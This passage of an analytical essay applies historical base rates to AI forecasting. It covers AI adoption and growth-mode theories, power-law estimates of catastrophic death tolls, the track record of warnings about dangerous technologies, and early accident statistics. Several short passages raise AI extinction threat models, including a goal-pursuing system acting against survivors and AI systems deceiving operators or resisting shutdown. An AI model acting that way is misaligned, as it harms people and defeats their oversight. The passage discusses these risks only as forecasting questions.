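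Most of this use is still shallow. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions. A Gallup survey in the third quarter of 2026 found that 16% of American employees used AI at work every day. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, who used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or about 0.5 percentage points a year, which is close to what steam added at its peak.

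The Census Bureau's survey results on employment are similar. In the survey that ended in February 2026, 2.3% of firms said AI had increased their workforce, 2.0% said it had reduced it, and the rest saw no change. These small percentages may be mostly noise, because two years earlier 5.4% of firms reported an effect when only about 5% used AI.

Official productivity figures are also inconclusive. American output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), but quarterly figures fluctuate. Growth over the whole year was 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, which is about the average since the late 1940s.

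AI companies' revenue has followed a very different pattern. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. OpenAI's annualized revenue was close to $70 billion by late September (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*), and Anthropic's reached about $81 billion at the end of October (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*). Anthropic warned in a filing that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*).

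This revenue has been doubling every four or five months, but the two companies' total is still about 0.1% of world output. Hanson's theory allows for this, since a new mode starts as a small part of the economy that grows at its own fast rate. But he warned that most fast-growing processes slow down once they become large. Computer hardware doubled every year or two for decades without the whole economy growing at anything like that rate.

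### Observations that would separate the classes

So far, these data fit both general-purpose technologies and growth modes. The history of electricity would suggest slow productivity gains, and Hanson's account fits them equally well because a new mode has hardly any effect until shortly before it takes over. In his illustration, the new mode raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% of its previous value in one year and by 6% in the next. Six years later, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Flat statistics in 2026 are therefore weak evidence against such a jump.

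Recent growth rates count against the growth models as their designers fitted them. Hanson's preferred model implies that world output would grow about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled. In Roodman's basic equation, the growth rate is 1/(B × years until the explosion), where B is a fitted constant and the explosion is the point at which output becomes infinite. An explosion in 2047 would mean growth of nearly 9% in 2026, but the world economy is growing by about 3%. At 3%, the same equation puts the explosion in the 2080s, and each further year of growth at that rate moves it a year later.

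The next few years should be more informative, especially in three respects:

- **World growth.** If AI resembles electricity or computing, even a strong effect would probably keep world growth below 5% a year. Several years above 6%, still rising and not a rebound from a recession, would favor a growth revolution.
- **AI revenue.** Four more years of tripling would take the two companies' revenue from about 0.1% of world output to about 10%. The general-purpose class predicts a slowdown well before then. If there is none, AI must either displace a great deal of other spending or make the whole economy grow faster.
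- **Output and labor.** Davidson's loop requires machines to replace workers, so output should accelerate even if total working hours fall. Earlier general-purpose technologies moved people into new jobs but still needed them.

The clearest test of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would come if AI could do nearly all cognitive work reliably and cheaply. A decade of 3% growth after that would be strong evidence that organizations and laws determine how fast AI raises growth, and strong evidence against Davidson's theory. Slow growth before then would be little evidence against the theory, because its feedback loop wouldn't have started yet.

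## The size distribution of wars, pandemics and disasters

Historians have estimated the death tolls of hundreds of wars, famines and epidemics, so forecasters have far more cases for a base rate of catastrophe than Hanson had for growth modes. But the AI scenarios that worry people most involve more deaths than any disaster on record. Forecasters therefore have to use the sizes of past disasters to estimate how often much larger ones should happen.

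### Eleven catastrophes since 1500

Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, made a simple count in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*. He combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labor, and divided each death toll by the world population at the time. He then kept the events that killed at least 1% of humanity in less than a decade. Seventeen qualified, 11 of them since 1500. His working draft, *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, lists them:

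| Event since 1500 | Share of humanity killed |
|---|---|
| Second World War, 1939–45 | 3.1% |
| Spanish flu, 1918–20 | 2.2% |
| Cocoliztli epidemic, Mexico, 1545–48 | 1.7% |
| Deccan famine, India, 1630–32 | 1.4% |
| Smallpox in Mexico, 1519–20 | 1.3% |
| Famines in east-central China, 1907–11 | 1.3% |
| Bengal famine, 1769–73 | 1.2% |
| Chalisa famine, India, 1783–84 | 1.2% |
| Doji bara famine, India, 1789–93 | 1.2% |
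| Famines in India, China, Brazil and elsewhere, 1876–79 | 1.2% |
| First World War, 1914–18 | 1.1% |

Eleven events in a little over 500 years is about 2% a year. Steinhardt also gives a rate of 0.2% a year for events that kill at least 10% of humanity, which means a 5% chance over 25 years. He took that rate from a fitted curve, on which an event ten times as large is ten times as rare. It couldn't be counted directly, because no event since 1500 came close to 10%. The full list contains two earlier events above 10%, the Black Death (27%) and the Plague of Justinian in the sixth century (15%). Two in 2,000 years is 0.1% a year, half the rate from the curve, so the two estimates roughly agree.

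The count depends on his cutoffs. The ten-year limit excludes the Taiping Rebellion in China, which lasted from 1850 to 1864. China's famine of 1959–61 isn't on the list either, though some historians' estimates put its deaths above 1%. Records also get better over time. Steinhardt found that catastrophes seem to become more common in the 1500s and again in the 1900s. Even famines do, though they should have become rarer as farming improved. He suspects that earlier writers missed many catastrophes.

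Six of the 11 events were famines. If better food production has ended famines on that scale, as Steinhardt hopes, the rate from the other causes is only about 1% a year.

### How a power law works

Steinhardt's curve is an example of a power law, the standard model for the sizes of disasters. It applies above some minimum size, x_min, and gives the chance that an event which reaches the minimum also reaches a larger size x:

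P(size ≥ x) = (x_min/x)^α.

The exponent α determines how quickly large events become rare. A tenfold increase in size makes an event 10^α times rarer, which is ten times if α is 1 and about three times if α is 0.5. The estimate of α is 1 divided by the average of the natural logarithm of x/x_min across events.

With a minimum of 1%, this formula gives an exponent of about 1.4 for all 17 events on Steinhardt's list and 2.7 for the 11 since 1500. His own curve has an exponent of 1. The next table keeps his rate of 2% a year for events that kill at least 1% of humanity and changes only the exponent.

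| Exponent | Chance within 25 years of an event killing at least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Steinhardt's curve) | 5% | 1% |
| 1.4 (all 17 events) | 2% | 0.2% |
| 2.7 (the 11 since 1500) | 0.1% | 0.001% |

The difference between exponents of 1 and 1.4 is well within the statistical error for 17 events, yet it changes the chance of losing half of humanity by a factor of five. The lowest row is probably too optimistic, because starting in 1500 happens to leave out the two worst events. The full list has the opposite problem, because chroniclers were more likely to record the Black Death than a medieval famine that killed 1% of humanity. Missing small events make the exponent too low.

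### Why past averages understate the expected loss

Suppose a hazard kills a million people in 1% of years and a billion people in 0.01% of years. The expected loss is 10,000 + 100,000 = 110,000 deaths a year. But 99% of centuries pass without the larger disaster, so averaging the losses over a typical century gives about 10,000 deaths a year.

When a power law has an exponent below 1, each tenfold increase in size makes events less than ten times rarer, so larger events contribute more to the expected loss than smaller ones at every scale. With no limit on size, the expected loss would be infinite. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) warns that the mean of such a distribution is so far into the tail that people almost never observe it, and recommends forecasting something else.

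In practice, no war or disease can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, used the world population as a cap on deaths and calculated the "shadow mean", the average that the fitted curve implies, including disasters that haven't happened yet. They had data on 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each killed at least 3,000 people, including civilians. After scaling death tolls to today's population, they found that conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths had killed an average of 18 million people, while the shadow mean was 37 million.

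Cirillo and Taleb did the same for disease in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), using 72 epidemics since 429 BC. The median epidemic killed 76,000 people and the average one killed 4.9 million. The Black Death accounted for almost two fifths of all the deaths. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, they report an average of 13.9 million and a shadow mean of 20.1 million. The gap between the average and the shadow mean is probably wider, because their formula and fitted values give a shadow mean of about 57 million for epidemics above that threshold. The same calculation gives 20 million for epidemics of all sizes, for which the recorded average is 4.9 million.

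### Richardson's law of war

In the 1940s, the British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson became the first to claim that the sizes of wars follow a power law and that new wars break out at random at a constant average rate.

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tested both claims on the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Both held up, although the power law fits only the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. Clauset's exponent of 1.53 is for the chance of a war of exactly a given size. The exponent for the chance of a war at least that large is 1 lower, or 0.53.

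At the historical pace, about 28 wars a century exceed 7,061 battle deaths. The Second World War had 16.6 million, so each has a chance of (7,061/16,634,907)^0.53, or 1.6%, of being at least as deadly. That implies a 37% chance per century of another war at least that deadly, and a 13% chance of one at least ten times as deadly. The exponent, 0.53, has a standard error of 0.07. Raising it by one standard error reduces the two chances per century to 23% and 6%, while lowering it by the same amount increases them to 55% and 24%.

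Clauset's own estimate is a 43% chance per century of a war as large as the Second World War. He got this by simulating histories, drawing each new war's size at random from the sizes of the 95 real wars. This method doesn't rely on the fitted exponent, but it can't produce a war larger than the largest real one.

### Has war declined?

The psychologist Steven Pinker and others have argued that war has become less common and less deadly, citing the "long peace" since 1945. If they are right, a base rate from the past two centuries is too high for the next century.

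Clauset counted wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths, the largest quarter of his data. Ten began between 1914 and 1939, or one every 2.7 years, and five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. The drop could be due to chance, because 62% of his simulated histories, in which the risk of war never changes, included a 64-year stretch at least as peaceful as 1940–2003. He estimated that the postwar pattern would have to continue for about another century before it was clearly more than luck.

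The 62% makes the long peace look more ordinary than it was, because it counts a quiet stretch anywhere in 181 years. Pinker's side had a reason to start with the Second World War, after which countries had nuclear weapons and new alliances, and didn't search for the quietest 64 years. If the risk was constant, the chance of five or fewer large wars in one particular period of that length is about 15%. That is too high to rule out luck, but it is much weaker support than 62% for the view that nothing has changed.

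Cirillo and Taleb reached a similar conclusion from their longer record. Conflicts that killed at least five million people came 93 years apart on average, with wide variation, so several decades without one are weak evidence about whether the risk has changed. Steinhardt's list also has nothing after 1945, and if the annual probability is 2%, there is roughly a 20% chance of a gap that long.

Part of the dispute is about whether to divide deaths by world population. This makes ancient wars look far worse and modern ones milder. Pinker does it because the result measures the risk to an individual. Clauset objects that it assumes wars grow in proportion to world population, so that a larger population in Canada would mean more deaths in a war in Yemen. He sees little evidence for that. Both raw counts and shares of population are legitimate measures, but a forecaster estimating the chance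 of losing a tenth of humanity needs shares, which show a larger decline.

The risk of war may still have fallen moderately. There have been so few large wars that Clauset's test could easily miss such a fall, and he acknowledges substantial evidence for one, including research on how alliances and trade prevent wars. He concludes only that any change can't have been dramatic. Six years later, he and his colleagues still described claims of a lasting decline as controversial.

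### Pandemics

The data on epidemics are worse than the data on wars. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalyzed Cirillo and Taleb's 72 cases and noticed that the Black Death is the only one between 737 and 1485. Europe and Asia surely had other epidemics in that time. Cirillo and Taleb had checked their result by deleting up to seven cases at random, but that can't correct for epidemics that are missing from the data because they were small or long ago.

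Corral also found that a log-normal distribution fits the cases as well as a power law. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve. It looks much like a power law over the range of the data, but its exponent in effect rises with size, so the very largest events are rarer. Curves fitted to the same 72 epidemics therefore give very different estimates beyond the data. Of epidemics that kill a million people, about 9% go on to kill a billion under Corral's power law, 2% under Cirillo and Taleb's, and 1% under the log-normal.

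In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marani, Katul and colleagues built a larger dataset of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, though they had death tolls for fewer than half. They stopped in 1945 because vaccines and modern treatments changed how epidemics end. They found that an epidemic's intensity, the share of humanity it killed per year, follows a power law in its upper range.

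Marani and colleagues' more important finding for base rates is that the number of epidemics per year varied ninefold over the period, which a single base rate would hide. They therefore kept the distribution of sizes fixed and let the frequency change. An epidemic as intense as the Spanish flu would be expected once every 91 years at the frequency around 1918, but once every 400 years at the frequency of 2000–2019. If new diseases emerged three times as often, which they think environmental change could cause, the interval would fall to 127 years.

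The studies give these exponents, all stated as the chance of an event at least as large as a given size:

| Data | What the study measured | Exponent | How much rarer a tenfold larger event is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wars between states (Clauset) | Battle deaths | 0.53 | 3.4 times |
| Conflicts of all kinds (Cirillo and Taleb) | All deaths | 0.67 | 4.7 times |
| 72 epidemics (Cirillo and Taleb) | All deaths | 0.62 | 4.2 times |
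| The same epidemics (Corral) | All deaths | 0.34 | 2.2 times |
| Epidemics, 1600–1945 (Marani and colleagues) | Share of humanity killed per year | 0.71 | 5.1 times |
| Catastrophes of all kinds (Steinhardt) | Share of humanity killed | 1 | 10 times |

Steinhardt's exponent is the highest, and he looked only at the very largest events. He also found that events that killed less than 1% of humanity are less common than his curve predicts. This could be due to missing records or to a curve that keeps getting steeper, as a log-normal does. If the curve does keep getting steeper, extending any of these exponents to still larger events would overstate the risk.

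### From large disasters to extinction

Clauset's exponent implies a 1.7% chance per century of a war with eight billion battle deaths, the whole human population. That is absurd, since battle deaths are mostly soldiers and an army can't consist of everyone on Earth, but the formula can't account for this.

Extending Steinhardt's curve to 100% of humanity, which he doesn't do, gives an extinction risk of 0.02% a year, or about 2% a century. At that rate, our species would have had almost no chance of surviving 200,000 years, and the bounds based on human survival are far lower. So either the curve bends downward somewhere above 10% of humanity, or the risk is much higher now than for most of human history, but we can't tell which from the death tolls.

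No recorded disaster has killed most of humanity. The worst in Steinhardt's data killed about a quarter. He mentions that the Toba supervolcano may have reduced the prehistoric human population by 97%, but many researchers doubt this. In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues estimated that a pandemic that kills most of humanity should now happen about once in 12,000 years, assuming a vaccine takes a year. Killing half of humanity in a year would take an epidemic almost 90 times as intense as the Spanish flu, the most intense in their data. Freitas-Groff also extrapolated beyond recorded cases when he included a power law for biological attacks, extended to eight billion deaths, among his extinction threats.

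The cap at the world population doesn't solve this. Cirillo and Taleb stretch the scale near the cap so that a power law can approach the cap but never reach it. This makes the average finite, which is all they needed. It also assigns zero probability to total extinction and a positive probability to near-extinction, and both results come from the choice of formula.

The processes that drive an event may also change as it grows. A pathogen that kills most of its hosts spreads less easily to the rest, and famine eases when fewer people need food. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) found direct evidence of such a change in data on yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008. In most conflicts, a tenfold rise from one year to the next was about as likely as a tenfold fall. Civil wars, however, tended to de-escalate once they became very large,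 which helps explain why few of them reach the size of the worst wars between states. The researchers found no such tendency in wars between states, but they had data on only 22 of those.

Such brakes are a reason to expect fewer extinctions than a power law predicts, but they don't all apply to every threat. The usual argument for extinction from AI involves a system that pursues a goal and could deliberately keep acting against the survivors, which a virus can't do. Wars and plagues provide almost no evidence about whether such a system is likely.

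### A benchmark for claims about AI

Forecasters can still use these rates as a general rate of catastrophe to compare with claims about AI. If someone gives AI a 10% chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity in the next 25 years, and Steinhardt's curve gives all historical causes together a 5% chance, the claim implies that AI is twice as dangerous as those causes combined. An exponent of 1.4 raises that ratio to five, and 2.7 raises it to a hundred. Anyone making the claim needs arguments strong enough to support a difference of that size.

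Steinhardt makes almost exactly this claim. He expects AI to add 10 percentage points to the 5%, because AI systems share several features with past causes of mass death. They can copy themselves and adapt quickly, as pathogens do, and people could train them to coordinate in large groups, as armies do. Against this, he notes that none of the many technologies people have developed has caused a catastrophe by his definition. He got the 5% from his data, but the additional 10 points are his personal judgment.

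The 5% doesn't measure the risk from AI itself, because the list contains famines, epidemics and wars but nothing resembling a machine that acts on its own. It isn't an upper limit either, because a new cause of death would add to the old ones. But a forecaster can't always add a separate estimate for AI to the 5%, because some deaths could result from both AI and an older cause. This would happen if a government used AI to design a pathogen, or if AI set off a war between major powers. A forecaster who had already raised the estimates for pandemics and war on account of AI would count those deaths twice.

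## Records of past warnings about dangerous technologies

A common reply to warnings about AI is that earlier predictions of great harm from new technologies were wrong. Grady and Castro (2023) make this argument about generative AI in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*. They describe a cycle in which fear of a technology spreads, the technology becomes ordinary, and the alarmists move on to the next one. They write that "the tech apocalypse never arrives" and want policymakers to hold off on new laws aimed at generative AI until the panic fades.

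A single historical example proves very little about warnings of dangerous technology. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander discusses the argument that people once feared coffee, which turned out to be fine. He answers with tobacco and leaded gasoline, which people should have feared more. He admits that his own side also argues from single examples when it points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. An example that someone went looking for shows only that at least one exists, which everybody already knew.

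The argument is much stronger as a base rate. In this version, only a small share of serious warnings that a new technology would cause great harm came true, and warnings about AI belong to this class, so a forecaster should start from that share. This version allows for exceptions like tobacco, and in principle someone could check it by counting past warnings and how many came true. Alexander puts such a count somewhere between "nobody has done it" and "impossible in principle", but a few researchers have come closer to one than that suggests.

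### How to count warnings

A usable dataset needs warnings chosen without regard to how they turned out, and scoring rules fixed in advance. The compiler has to decide whether "this might be dangerous, and we should study it" counts as a warning or only a firm prediction does, and whether to include warnings from people who don't know the subject. The compiler also has to decide how much of the predicted harm must occur, and by when, because a warning with no deadline can be scored as correct but never as wrong.

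Even the type of harm a warning predicted can be unclear. Alexander notes that kings feared coffeehouses would foster revolution, and people did plot revolutions in them. The warning about coffee is false if it was about health, but arguably true if it was about politics.

Here are eight invented warnings:

| Warning | Source | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A | Scientist | The predicted harm, on time |
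| B | Scientist | The predicted harm, 20 years late |
| C | Scientist | A government banned the technology, and no harm followed |
| D | Scientist | No harm |
| E | Campaigner | Much less harm than predicted |
| F | Campaigner | Experts still disagree |
| G | Newspaper | No harm |
| H | Newspaper, which only asked whether there was a danger | No harm |

The next table adds one scoring rule at a time and keeps all the earlier ones, except where a later rule relaxes them.

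| Rule | Share that came true |
|---|---|
| Count everything, and require the predicted harm on time | 1 of 8 (13%) |
| Leave out H, which predicted nothing | 1 of 7 (14%) |
| Ignore deadlines | 2 of 7 (29%) |
| Accept smaller harms | 3 of 7 (43%) |
| Leave out F until experts agree | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Leave out C, because the ban may have prevented the harm | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Count only scientists | 2 of 3 (67%) |

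Each rule is defensible, and together they raise the share fivefold, so someone who already knows the cases can pick the rules that give the answer they want.

### Lists of ignored dangers and false alarms

The best-known collection is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. Its first volume, published in 2001, had 14 case studies, and a second in 2013 added 20 more. The 2001 volume included only dangers that officials had failed to act on despite early warnings, so every warning in it came true by design. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable.

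For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, went looking for those examples themselves. They searched the literature, interviewed experts and found 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm. Many came from critics of regulation, including the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*. They then checked each case against scientific reviews:

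| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing the risk could create another one | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

A case counted as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted and scientists had at least "high confidence" that the risk didn't exist. A critic writing for Cambridge Network objected that this definition excludes too much, and the critic is right if the purpose is to score warnings. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was false, but Hansen and Tickner don't count it because no government stopped the vaccinations. Counting all 11 unregulated alarms as false gives 15 false alarms and 28 real risks. This slightly overstates the number of false alarms, since one of the 11 was the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured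 thousands of women.

About two thirds of the settled cases on a list of supposed false alarms turned out to be real, but a case could count as real even if the harm was limited. Acid rain counted because it damaged some high-altitude spruce forests in the eastern United States, although researchers had found no harm to most forests.

In the 32 undecided cases, the warning could still prove right or wrong. One case is mobile phones. A 2024 review for the World Health Organization found no link between them and brain cancer. Another is Teflon. In 2023 the organization's cancer agency classified PFOA, a chemical long used to make Teflon, as a human carcinogen.

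One of the four accepted false alarms came partly from trusting base rates. When a new swine flu infected soldiers in New Jersey in 1976, experts noted that a new flu strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic. They also thought big epidemics came about every 11 years and the next was due. The government set out to vaccinate the whole country against an epidemic that never came. It stopped after vaccinating 40 million people because some of them had developed a rare neurological disease.

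Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are far rarer than ignored dangers. Their evidence can't establish that, because neither of their lists is a sample of warnings in general. The agency chose its 14 cases as examples of ignored dangers, and critics had chosen most of the 88 cases as examples of false alarms.

### The closest thing to a fair sample

The sociologist Allan Mazur's book *True Warnings and False Alarms* examines 31 American controversies over technology and health from between 1948 and 1971. Mazur took the cases from a 1977 book by Edward Lawless, who had collected them when many of the outcomes were still unclear. With about 30 more years of evidence, Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 invalid, according to a review of the same name in *Resources*.

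That is 58%, and if the 31 cases were a random sample, the margin of error would run from about 40% to 75%. This figure is hard to reconcile with the claim that people are nearly always wrong about new technologies. However, Lawless's list is biased because it includes only warnings that caused a public controversy. It also covers health hazards like thalidomide, not machines that escape human control.

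Mazur also looked for early signs that could have separated true warnings from false ones. Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing ordinary research at recognized institutions were true more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. A warning was also more likely to be true if it came when the news wasn't already full of other health scares, but the amount of hype around it made no difference.

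On these criteria, AI is a mixed case. Many of the people giving the warnings are leading researchers in the field, but they often do so in open letters and interviews, and there are many other alarms about AI. The criteria are based on only 31 cases, so they may not apply to new ones.

### Two collections without a score

AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* looks for past efforts that resemble work on AI risk. To qualify, an effort had to address a new danger that was complicated to predict and that did not concern most respected scientists. It also had to begin at least 15 years before the expected harm, be useful for little else, and give little feedback on whether it was working. The search found four reasonable matches, all about nuclear weapons. Three were efforts by Szilard, including a secret patent on the chain reaction, and the fourth was a 1914 novel by H. G. Wells.

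Physicists did build the weapons, but the four responses all concerned the same danger, so they are closer to a single case than to a base rate. AI Impacts had assessed only how well the examples fit, not whether the efforts succeeded.

People who say that fears of technology are always wrong are often thinking of the kind of history in psychologist Amy Orben's *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), which describes recurring worries about what novels, radio, comics, television, video games and social media do to the young. In 1941, for example, a pediatrician reported that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the movies.

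Orben chose these cases to illustrate a pattern and didn't count how many of the fears were justified. In her account, politicians hand each new worry to scientists, who start from scratch and work too slowly to settle it. The public then loses interest because a newer technology arrives. So the end of a panic isn't evidence that the fear was wrong. Orben expects that someone will eventually invent a seriously harmful technology, if they haven't already.

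### Six warnings and their outcomes

How researchers score a past warning depends a great deal on when they score it. In 1924, five workers died at a New Jersey refinery that made the lead additive for gasoline. The following year Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that lead poisoning from car exhaust would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the public noticed. A government committee found no good grounds for a ban, and a researcher scoring Henderson's warning in 1950 would probably have marked it false. The United States began to phase lead out only in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in 2021.

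A British factory inspector reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers, but Britain didn't ban the material completely until 1999. Deaths from mesothelioma, a cancer caused by inhaling asbestos, run to hundreds of thousands, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*.

A warning can look false because people heeded it, as happened with CFCs, the gases once used in spray cans and refrigerators. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, and the worst of the predicted harm never happened. By 1994 critics of environmental regulation were listing ozone loss as a false alarm, and it is one of Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases. But the warning was right, because scientists had measured the loss,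 including the hole over Antarctica, before the cuts took effect.

The warning about the Y2K bug is harder to score. Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year and could mistake 2000 for 1900. Businesses and governments spent some $300 billion or more on repairs, and very little went wrong. The European Environment Agency considered the warning a possible false alarm for future study. Some countries that had prepared much less also had few serious problems, which suggests that much of the spending was unnecessary. But those countries used software that suppliers elsewhere had already fixed. The bug did cause some errors, including in Sheffield, England, where a hospital computer miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

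In the early 1970s, some biologists feared that their own experiments might create deadly germs. Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a cancer-causing virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but colleagues talked him out of it. He then chaired a committee that asked for a pause on some experiments in 1974, and a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced the pause with strict guidelines a year later. According to AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, regulators gradually relaxed the guidelines and the experiments remained mostly safe. Safety under relaxed rules is better evidence of a false alarm than safety under strict rules would have been. Berg said in 2007 that the biologists had overestimated the risks but had been sensible to be careful, because they had no data.

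Scientists on the Manhattan Project wondered whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. They calculated that it wouldn't, and then tested the bomb. Accounts differ on how sure they were. The novelist Pearl Buck recalled Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, saying that he would have stopped if the chance had been more than about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work, said that ignition had always been impossible. The case is a poor example of a failed prediction of catastrophe, because the people who raised the danger had rejected it before the test.

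### Which warnings people remember

These cases are famous, and whether a warning becomes famous depends a lot on how it turned out. People repeat absurd fears because they're funny, and after a disaster, investigators and lawyers find the memo that predicted it. Hardly anyone remembers a mild warning, such as one that a new glue might irritate the skin, whether it was right or wrong. Nobody knows whether these effects make the overall share of warnings that proved right look higher or lower than it was.

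Heeded warnings lower the apparent accuracy of past warnings, because the harm they predicted may never occur. Suppose that 50 of 100 warnings are correct, and that people prevent the harm in 30 of those cases. A historian who counts only visible harm will find that 20% came true and conclude that most of the warnings were wrong, even though half were correct.

The record also leaves out dangers that nobody foresaw. Companies had sold CFCs for more than 40 years before anyone warned about the ozone layer. Such cases matter for estimating how often new technologies turn out to be dangerous, but not for estimating how reliable warnings are.

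### Warnings of extinction

*Red teaming existential risk from AI* cites critics who say the base rate for human extinction is zero, though it calls this only mild comfort. Every warning of extinction so far has failed or is unresolved, but nobody would be left to record one that came true. The failed warnings therefore have the same selection problem as humanity's survival, and add little to the evidence that survival provides.

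There have also been very few serious warnings. AI Impacts found five cases in which scientists considered whether their work might end the world or come close to it. The bomb, the DNA experiments and a particle collider did not cause the feared catastrophes, while the arguments over AI and over sending messages to aliens continue. Even with no selection effect, if all three resolved warnings were wrong, the true rate of correct warnings could still be as high as 63% (the 95% upper bound from the exact version of the rule of three). Adding religious prophecies and other beliefs in the coming of a new world would make the sample much larger, but these are a very different kind of warning.

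Most researchers who warn about AI give a probability, and humanity's survival doesn't refute a low probability of extinction. The median researcher in a survey that AI Impacts cites put the chance of outcomes such as extinction at 5% to 10%. If experts had correctly given each of ten technologies a 5% chance of causing extinction, there would be about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that none of them did.

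The physicists who assessed the collider in 1999 relied on evidence from cosmic rays rather than the record of past warnings. Cosmic rays have hit the Moon for billions of years, in collisions much like those planned for the collider, without destroying it. From this the physicists calculated an upper limit on the chance of one feared disaster, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100 billion depending on their assumptions. People on Earth could have noticed the Moon's destruction, so this evidence doesn't depend on their own survival. The physicists also cited an argument that such collisions can't make empty space collapse, because the universe has survived so many of them. AI Impacts is skeptical of that argument, since a collapse would have left nobody to observe it.

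Physicists could argue that particle colliders were safe because the Moon has survived cosmic-ray collisions, and the atomic bomb's designers could use agreed theory to calculate the risk of igniting the atmosphere. AI researchers have no comparable natural evidence or agreed theory. They can still score warnings about less powerful AI systems, such as warnings that a system will deceive its operators or resist being shut down, because people will survive to see whether those come true.

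## Early accident records of new technologies

Most accidents with a new technology leave people alive to count them. Dividing the count by how much people used the technology gives an accident rate. The accident records for boilers, airplanes, reactors and spacecraft go back to their first years, and a record for AI is starting to accumulate.

### How to build an accident rate

Calculating an accident rate requires a definition of an accident, a count of accidents, and a measure of exposure, such as flights or reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). Aviation has some of the best records of any industry, yet its rate for 2025 depends on whose figures you use. The table compares Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) with figures from the airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), and the United Nations aviation agency, ICAO.

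| Source | Flights covered | Accidents | Fatal accidents | Accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | Larger commercial jets | 36 | 3 | 1.1 |
| IATA | Commercial jets and turboprops | 51 | 8 | 1.3 |
| ICAO | Scheduled flights only | 85 | 4 | 2.2 |

Boeing left out the year's deadliest crash, Air India 171, because an international study group still listed its category as unknown. IATA counts damage only if it exceeds $1 million or 10% of the aircraft's insured value, whichever is lower. The dollar figure hasn't changed since 2005, so as prices rise, more minor damage counts as an accident.

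Accident rates also depend on whether they are measured per departure or per mile. Savage (1999), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, explains that analysts usually prefer departures because most crashes happen during takeoff or landing. The average American flight roughly doubled in length between 1950 and the 1990s, which would have about halved the risk per mile even if the risk per flight had stayed the same.

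Measuring a rate precisely also takes many accidents. If accidents happen independently, a count of 3 is consistent with a true average from 0.6 to 8.8 (the 95% range). For a count of 100, the range is 81 to 122, which is much narrower relative to the count. ICAO recorded a fall in fatal accidents from 10 in 2024 to 4 in 2025 and called it a significant achievement. If the risk had been the same in both years, 2025 would have had four or fewer of those 14 accidents about 9% of the time. IATA, which covers more kinds of flight, recorded a rise from 7 to 8.

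### Boilers and airplanes

Early records of boiler accidents count explosions but not exposure, such as the number of boilers in use. A US government report in 1848 listed 233 explosions on American steamboats since 1816, which had killed about 2,560 people. On land, engineers counted about 10,000 boiler explosions in North America between 1870 and 1910, with more than 1,300 a year by the end of that period. The number of boilers was also growing, so the counts alone can't show whether a typical boiler was becoming more dangerous. After an explosion killed 58 people at a Massachusetts shoe factory in 1905, the state set construction rules, other states followed, and explosions eventually became rare.

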